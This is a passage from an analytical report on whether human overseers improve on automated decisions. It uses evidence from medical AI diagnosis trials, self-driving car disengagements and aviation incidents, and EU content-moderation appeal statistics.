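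For the first step, the essay cites studies such as a test of OpenAI's o3 model on 377 complex cases. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of them, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another study, Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, held 159 consultations with actors. It prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of them, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. The essay also cites a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those who had standard care.

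These comparisons support the claim that AI can outperform a doctor who works without it. They don't test the second step, which requires comparing AI alone with AI used by a doctor. For that step, the essay relies mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields and the GPT-4 trial from 2024. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. That result doesn't show that doctors made the AI's performance worse, so it could justify leaving the doctor out to save money, but not on grounds of safety.

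The essay makes an exception for radiology, arguing that people and AI still work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment fits neither the exception nor the rule well. Their AI beat most radiologists, and working together brought no gain on average, but radiologists were still better than the AI at cases where its predictions were uncertain.

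Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and their two co-authors also apply their standards unevenly. As epocrates reports, they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the 2024 trial they rely on used GPT-4, which is also out of date. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, so both men have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

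John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Many patients would probably say no, but their preference does not show whether a doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate.

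The physician Robert Wachter accepted that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene may then worsen its diagnoses. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when members of the public described a case to it than when it received a written vignette.

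Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the people in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake that a real patient would be less likely to make. They also cited a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI interviewed each patient and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patient and could read the AI's recommendation, but reviewers rated the doctors' recommendations worse than the AI's.

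This is the essay's best answer to the objection that AI outperforms doctors only on written cases, because the AI collected the facts itself. But it covers a narrow part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, in virtual urgent care, and that the AI gave no recommendation in about a fifth of them. A clinic without doctors would need another way to treat those patients. Online visits also leave out most of the physical examination, where a doctor is most likely to learn something that the AI cannot.

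In nearly all the trials that compare doctors with language models, the doctor and the AI also read the same written vignette, so the doctor can correct the AI only by reasoning better about the text. In a clinic, the doctor might also notice that the patient is short of breath or find that the abdomen is tender. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have a further advantage because they have learned from many texts written in this format. Vignettes are a fair test of reasoning, but they probably underestimate how often a doctor has a good reason to override the AI.

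Wachter expects AI to learn to handle messy, real cases eventually. The deeper disagreement is about what doctors contribute besides choosing a diagnosis and a treatment, and how much patients will keep valuing it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler think those contributions are worth less than the lives that more accurate care would save.

The trials with written cases cannot show how many lives that would be. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that better scores for diagnosis or following guidelines do not always lead to better health. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the assistant improved clinicians' notes without a clear effect on treatment failure. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm.

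## Do drivers and pilots who take over from automation prevent accidents?

Drivers and pilots who take over from automation have prevented some accidents and caused others, and public records rarely show which is more common. A driver who grabs the wheel changes where the car goes and how everyone nearby reacts. To judge whether that prevented an accident, analysts have to estimate what the software would have done, and most published figures don't include such an estimate.

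### Counting disengagements

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving, usually during a test of a self-driving car. The driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, because they feel unsure, or because the test route has ended. The software may also return control to the driver after detecting a fault.

For years, California required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank the companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published these figures for 2025:

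| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's. Zoox may have better software, its cars may have driven on easier roads, or its drivers may have waited longer before stepping in.

Suppose a car makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. A cautious driver stops nine of them and also takes over 91 times when nothing is wrong, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. A relaxed driver using the same software stops only five and takes over needlessly five times, which gives 10,000. The relaxed driver misses five dangerous mistakes instead of one, but the published figure looks ten times better. A company could improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking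 over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

Companies also counted disengagements differently. The Robot Report notes that California let each company decide what a disengagement was, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the result "a messy statistic". By 2020 the companies were questioning the value of the data, according to Claims Journal (2020).

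### California's new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the disengagement report in new rules announced on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

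The old legal definition was narrower than that. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Even the regulator describes the requirement more broadly, so it is not surprising that companies read it in different ways.

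The new rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving itself reliably. The monthly reports give the time, place and cause in plain language. Companies must include every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", even if a simulation predicted that the car would not have crashed. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of the announcement.

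Companies must also report their test mileage, driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking by the software on faster roads. For each braking event, they must state what the software detected, or that it recognised no object.

These reports should give a better idea of how often the software fails, but they will reveal less about the drivers. The figures no longer include cases where a driver takes over needlessly from a car that is working properly, so many takeovers are missing from the public record. Companies may also still count failures differently. If a car misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, one company may call the misjudgement a malfunction and another may not. The rule covers "degraded" performance as well as outright failure, but doesn't say how bad a decision has to be to count.

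### Simulating the missing seconds

Waymo has simulated the seconds after each takeover as if the driver had done nothing, and published the results in Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They cover 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained driver at the wheel. For each disengagement, the company proceeded as follows:

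1. It gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings. It used the version of the software that the car had been running at the time.
2. It simulated where the software would have steered the car, and checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If the paths overlapped, it replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid a collision. The model includes a reaction time and limits on how hard someone can brake or swerve.
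4. If the two still touched, it estimated the severity from what the car had hit, the speed and the angle.

The third step matters because other road users had reacted to what the driver actually did. Suppose the software starts to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement. The driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the car behind doesn't slow down either. If the simulation kept the recorded movements of the car behind, that car would run into the back of the slowing Waymo. If the Waymo had really slowed down, the driver behind would probably have braked.

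The paper counts every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It also includes 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, during which there was one collision.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible minor injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

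Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but less severely because the driver had taken over. The cars therefore had 19 real contacts with a driver, and the simulations predict 46 without one. By this estimate, the drivers prevented 27 contacts, or one every 226,000 miles. The estimate doesn't subtract any contacts that takeovers caused, because the paper doesn't count those separately.

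In nearly all the contacts, someone else had broken a rule or driven badly, so most of these catches did not correct an obvious mistake by the software. In four of the simulated contacts, for example, a car tried to pass the Waymo on the right while the Waymo was signalling and slowing down for a right turn. The test driver took over, but in the simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided.

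More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation. The other 29 were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. In California, Waymo had reported one every 11,000 miles the year before, according to Robohub. The roads were different, but much of this fifty-fold gap probably comes from how disengagements were defined, because Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode.

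The drivers therefore took over more than 1,000 times for each contact they prevented. That can still be worthwhile, since taking over on a quiet road has almost no downside and many of these disengagements were routine.

### What the simulation assumes about other people

Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, although real people differ in how fast they react and whether they are paying attention. In one simulated crash, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The software braked the Waymo to a halt, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. If that assumption is wrong, the human takeover may not have prevented a crash.

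Errors in the other direction, where the simulation misses a contact that the driver prevented, could matter more. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have prevented one, for instance if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment. At least 29,000 disengagements had no simulated contact. If one in 1,000 of them would have ended in a contact, the drivers prevented about 29 more, which would double the estimate. The paper suggests, as a future improvement, a model that assigns a probability to each possible reaction, which could account for this.

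Waymo staff wrote the paper, which describes software from 2019 and uses the company's private models of human behaviour. Its 6.1 million miles are too few to measure how often drivers prevent severe crashes, because none of the real or simulated contacts was severe.

The results are also weak evidence of what an ordinary car owner would do, because Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness.

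### Cars with and without a person on board

A more direct test would run the same software on the same roads, with a safety driver in some cars and nobody in the others. Waymo's 2020 figures come close to this but cover far too few driverless miles. The driverless cars had one contact in 65,000 miles, compared with one per 321,000 miles for the supervised cars. With only one contact, the true driverless rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million.

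Even with larger driverless fleets, comparing the crash rates of driverless and supervised cars does not show whether safety drivers prevent crashes. California makes companies test with a driver before they test without one, so driverless cars tend to have newer software and to operate where the company already trusts it. They might therefore crash less than supervised cars even if the safety drivers were preventing crashes.

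Most published comparisons are between automated cars and human drivers. Waymo claims over 90% fewer collisions than human drivers, according to *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026). *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes a study that also found robotaxis safer than human drivers. These results support replacing the driver, but they don't show whether adding a supervisor would prevent some of the remaining crashes. A person who drives worse than the software can still notice when it makes a strange mistake. For example, someone at the wheel might have stopped the Waymo robotaxis that drove through construction zones. In autumn 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after these incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction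 zone incidents*.

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". Even if "notable" covered every serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 127,000 miles, because zero events in *n* miles gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's service with the Cybercab, its fully autonomous taxi. Without the mileage, or a similar fleet with safety monitors for comparison, we can't tell how monitors would have affected that number.

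Some Tesla robotaxi crashes happened because a person took over. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street in Austin and would not move. The onboard safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third crash with a remote driver happened later in Houston, according to Electrek (2026), bringing the total to three of the 22 crashes Tesla has reported to federal regulators.

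The software had failed in the fence crash too, because it was stuck. But the operator made things worse by driving the car over a kerb, which was more dangerous than leaving it stationary. Tesla's remote staff have more ways to cause harm than Waymo's, because they can steer and accelerate, while Waymo's only advise the car. However, three crashes are not enough to judge Tesla's staff by unless the company also reveals how often they drive and how often they get a car safely out of the way.

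Having a monitor on board also puts one more person at risk of injury. Tesla described 17 crashes in May 2026, and the worst injury came when an SUV hit a robotaxi from behind while the robotaxi was moving forward at 2 mph. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation, according to Electrek.

Tesla also sells a system called Full Self-Driving to ordinary drivers, who are supposed to supervise it. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden it in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The software might have crashed too, so the override was not necessarily a break. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old whose Tesla hit a patrol car told police he had fallen asleep while the car was in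 self-driving mode. If the system was driving, his failure to intervene was a miss.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Drivers usually respond within a few seconds when the car asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds between the request and the driver's first action. At 65 mph, a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

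Drivers who take over quickly from automation can still crash, because they may not steer steadily at first. In *Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after regaining control.

Safety drivers have a harder job, because often nothing alerts them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly on a track for half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, so reminders to watch the road would not have helped them. Many of them had expected the car to deal with it.

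The experiment measured how often participants failed to take over when they should have, but not how often they took over wrongly. The obstacle was also certain to appear, whereas a supervisor on public roads may wait months for a comparable event. That wait could make real supervisors slower to react, although professional test drivers have training the participants lacked.

### When pilots disagree with the computer

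Accident investigators reconstruct flights in much more detail than companies reconstruct ordinary takeovers. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the Airbus A330's three air data units began sending false readings. The readings indicated that the nose was too high, so the flight computers pushed it down. The autopilot was already off, but the computers could still override the pilots' commands to prevent a stall. The captain pulled back on the control stick, which had no effect at first, but then the aircraft responded and he brought it back up. A few minutes later it pitched down again.

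At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, many by hitting the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth airport in Western Australia and landed safely. In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to a flaw in how the computers handled repeated spikes in the data, and approved of the crew's response.

The pilots clearly helped, but it's difficult to say how much they contributed to the recovery from each dive. The false commands were brief, and the aircraft had plenty of height, dropping 650 feet in the first dive and 400 feet in the second. The pilots' decision to land early with a fault that nobody on board could explain may have mattered more than pulling back on the stick.

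In the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, following the automated system would have been safer than following the human controller. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which issues commands for one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev and a command to descend to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, even though the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

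If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended, so the outcome without this override is unusually clear. In this report's terms, the Tupolev's crew made a break.

But in their 2004 report, the German accident investigators did not blame only the crew. The controller was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. The rules on whether to obey TCAS or a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when the crew of a Japan Airlines jumbo jet descended on a controller's instruction while TCAS was telling them to climb. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite.

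The two crews also had different information. The Qantas captain could feel the aircraft dive and see that nothing justified it. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute, in the dark, to choose between two conflicting instructions, and the controller gave them the wrong position for the other aircraft.

### When the computer takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of where the ground is. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision system since 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and his aircraft dived. The system pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness and flew home.

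The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. These claims are stronger than most about overrides, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed without it.

The designers were as concerned about wrong takeovers as about missed ones. A sudden climb during an attack or in close formation could kill someone, and pilots who found the system annoying would switch it off. They therefore gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. It waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can still override it. This very high threshold for stepping in makes sense because the system needs only a moment to act, whereas a human supervisor who waited that long would be too late.

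### Flights on which nothing went wrong

Investigators write reports about accidents and serious incidents, but usually not about flights where the crew noticed a fault, corrected it and landed on time. Accident files therefore include most of the disasters that pilots cause but very few of those they prevent.

Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record problems and how the crew deals with them. An expert group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration used such observations in a 2013 report on automated flight systems. The report found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, 2019).

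Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it was involved in about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so about 49 million times, or roughly 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

Pilots prevented fewer than 49 million accidents, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have harmed nobody if the crew had ignored them. The figure also includes faults outside the aircraft's automation, and the human errors include mistakes by people who weren't overriding anything. Still, if more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have led to an accident without the pilots, they prevented more accidents than human error contributed to.

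To find the true proportion, researchers would have to sample those ordinary malfunctions and simulate each flight without the crew's response, as Waymo did with its disengagements. The simulation would also need to include the aircraft's backup systems, which would often have handled the fault without the crew's help.

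## What do appeals against content moderation show about who was right?

Platforms reverse millions of moderation decisions when users appeal, but we can't tell from appeals how many of their decisions were wrong. Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, restrict or leave alone. It is easier to check than driving, because a second person can look at the same post. But appeals only cover decisions that somebody contested, and a reversal only shows that the second reviewer disagreed with the first.

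Restoring a harmless post that software removed is a catch, and restoring one that really did break the rules is a break.

### From removal to an outside ruling

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives users several ways to contest a decision. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has figures for the first half of 2025 that show how many posts reach each stage:

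1. Facebook removes a post. It removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary content (not adverts or items for sale) in the EU, 81% of them automatically.
2. Facebook tells the user about the removal and how to challenge it.
3. The user complains to Facebook, which reviews its decision. It received 2.25 million complaints about these removals and restored 786,034 pieces of content. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide.
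4. A user who still disagrees can go to court or to an independent dispute body. The body is free or nearly free for the user, and the platform pays its costs. Its rulings are not binding, but the platform has to engage with them in good faith.

Facebook restored content in 35% of complaints, but the restored content was only 3.3% of everything it removed. Both percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

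Users can also complain if a platform leaves up a post they reported. Facebook received 1.94 million of these complaints and removed the content in 9.8% of cases.

### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals across platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated newer figures from very large platforms' official reports.

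| Appeals | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| To platforms, first two years (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| To platforms, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million decided | 39.1% |
| To outside bodies, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| To outside bodies, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |

The 52% covers only closed cases, and the Commission doesn't say how many of the 1,800 were closed, so we can't calculate how many decisions the outside bodies overturned.

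The 39.1% comes from the platforms' own counts, which they have had to collect in a common format since July 2025. It counts partial reversals and covers disputes over products as well as posts. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, YouTube in 9.6% of 7 million, and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5% of about 515,000. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so Maynard's percentage excludes them.

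YouTube's low rate might mean that it makes few mistakes, that many of its users appeal without good reason, or that its reviewers are reluctant to admit errors. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, which may also discourage people with good cases from appealing.

### Rulings made without seeing the post

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decides whether platforms have followed their own rules, taking human rights into account. Its staff first ask the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, they can sometimes use the user's link to look at a post that is still online. Otherwise, they may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026:

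| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Users won 88% of the time if the 7,378 default decisions are included, but a default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the content. If the platforms had been right in all the default cases, 17% of the contested decisions would have been wrong.

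Most default decisions concern suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram. Across all platforms, the centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35% of them. The platforms may also have been right about most of the suspensions it could not review, or they may have withheld content in their weakest cases. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, says the platforms often blame "operational limitations" for not supplying content (Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* (2026)).

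Default decisions probably explain much of the jump to 85.5% in Maynard's figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found against platforms in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo, who wrote the paper with colleagues, both work for User Rights.

Even a ruling based on the content doesn't count as an override until the platform acts on it. TikTok eventually handled nearly 90% of the content in User Rights' cases as the body recommended, compared with around 13% at Meta's platforms.

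### Hate speech left online

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left online after someone reported them as hate speech. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,006 cases, or 70%.

| Platform | Posts reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

These posts are not a random sample of reported hate speech. Across all subjects, three campaign groups submitted nearly half of the posts the centre reviewed that platforms had left up. Such groups know the rules and collect examples of platforms failing to enforce them. The centre sided with the three groups in 68% of their cases, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, in 84%. TikTok's higher rate might reflect which posts campaigners sent in as much as how well TikTok moderates.

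The disputes still show what kinds of mistakes platforms make. Most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. Hughes also attributes mistakes to weak attention to context and to users who replace letters in slurs with symbols. A reviewer who speaks the language and has time to look at the context has an advantage over the first moderator or filter.

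The centre also found that platforms had wrongly removed posts, overturning 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed. If platforms simply removed more posts, they would probably leave up less hate speech but delete more legitimate posts.

### Why a 30% reversal rate can mean almost anything

Like the bail records, appeals leave out many of the outcomes needed to judge the original decisions. Suppose three platforms each remove 10,000 posts and receive 1,000 appeals. On each platform, the reviewers who decide the appeals never make a mistake, and they restore 300 posts.

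| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrongly removed posts that users appeal | 300 (100%) | 300 (10%) | 300 (5%) |
| Rightly removed posts that users appeal | 700 (7%) | 700 (10%) | 700 (17.5%) |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate among all removals | 3% | 30% | 60% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only on platform B, where people are equally likely to appeal whether or not the removal was right. On platform A, everyone with a good case appeals. On platform C, most people with a good case don't appeal, and people who broke the rules are more likely to.

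A high success rate for complaints can be misleading if few users complain. Facebook restored content in 94% of complaints about cybersecurity removals and 12% of complaints about hateful conduct removals. But users contested only 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals, compared with 21% of the hateful conduct removals, so Facebook restored about 2.5% of everything it removed in each category.

Facebook restored 3.3% of the content it removed. If its reviewers made the right decision every time they reviewed a removal, at least that share of removals was wrong. If every removal that nobody contested was also wrong, the error rate was 94%. The true rate is probably not close to either extreme, but the appeal figures can't narrow the range further.

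The design of the complaint system also affects who appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). If a platform makes appeals harder to file, it could receive fewer of them even while making just as many mistakes.

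A sudden change in the number of successful appeals can be more informative than the number itself. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals held steady, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly acting on more posts, though it doesn't show how many.

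### Checking a random sample

To find the error rate, a platform could take a random sample of removed posts, including those nobody appealed, and have people review them again without knowing the first decision. The platform would also need to mix in posts it left up, or the reviewers could guess that every post had been removed. If 10% of removals are wrong, the platform could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 removals, assuming the reviewers are right.

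Meta does part of this. In 2019, a group of experts it had commissioned told the company that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", as Davy recounts. Meta published its first global estimate of precision, the share of removals that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. By the end of the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

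Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Up to 10% of its removals could still have been wrong, because it removed less than 1% of all content.

The estimate of precision suggests that appeals miss most wrongful removals. If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU were wrong, it would have wrongly removed about 2.4 million posts and restored about a third of them after complaints. Users would have complained unsuccessfully about 7% of the rightly removed posts. These estimates are rough because the 10% is a global figure from a later period.

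Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of content that Meta has acted on. Sometimes two people review the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. This makes Meta's results much better evidence of who was right than appeals are. But they are not a published blind test, because Meta doesn't say whether reviewers know the original decision, how large the samples are or how often reviewers disagree.

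Precision also says nothing about harmful posts that the platform left up. That requires a second figure, *recall*, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that platforms reported for their automated moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025:

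| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

According to YouTube's own figures, its software was 98.9% accurate but found almost none of the content that broke the rules. This is possible because most content is harmless.

The platforms' own error estimates are also a reason not to rank them by reversal rates. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints but estimated that only 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints but estimated that 13.6% of its automated removals were wrong. The complaints and the estimates cover different sets of decisions, so YouTube's figures don't prove that it rejected valid complaints, but they are a reason to check whether it did.

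TikTok's reported accuracy also depends on how it is measured. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, well above the 91.8% for its automated moderation in the following six months. TikTok (2023) had earlier treated appeal outcomes as the relevant measure of how well its automated systems worked. If TikTok calculated the 99.2% that way, it counted wrongful removals as correct whenever nobody appealed them.

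### Software and human first decisions

To measure what human reviewers add to automated moderation, we need separate figures for posts that software removed and posts that people removed. Software makes most of the first decisions on some platforms. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

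Meta's "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta calls this only an approximate indicator, because some reversals do not correct an error and some errors are never reversed. The same rate for human removals would help compare people with automation, but the comparison would be unfair if people review the harder posts.

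The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't fill this gap yet. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million entries from eight platforms and found that X had marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though they came almost immediately after users posted. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would have software and people judge the same posts separately. Meta does something similar before it launches a new moderation tool. It records what the tool would have done without letting it act, and human reviewers then check those decisions. If the posts were sampled at random and reviewers judged them without seeing the tool's decisions, this method could show how the software would perform without an overseer.

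### When the second reviewer is wrong

Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer who misjudges one post in ten, at random, will restore 90 of the 100 harmless posts and 90 of the 900 that broke the rules. The reversal rate is 18%, although the software's error rate was only 10%. The reviewer has corrected 90 errors and introduced 90 new ones, so the net contribution is zero.

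Random mistakes by reviewers could therefore make Meta's moderation look worse than it is. If they misjudged 5% of the sample, a true error rate of about 4.4% would produce the 9% that Meta found on Facebook. But mistakes that reviewers share with Meta's software would make its moderation look better than it is. Meta trains the software on the decisions of human reviewers, so reviewers with the same training may approve the same errors.

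A change in reviewers' training can also change the results. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of prohibited nudity and sexual content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in training and review procedures, which affected how staff labelled the samples.

Outside reviewers are less likely to share a platform's blind spots, but they may interpret its rules differently. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred the nipples. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so. Because Meta accepted the recommendation, the case is stronger evidence of a mistake than one in which the platform rejects the reviewers' decision. But a rejection doesn't show that the platform's first decision was right.

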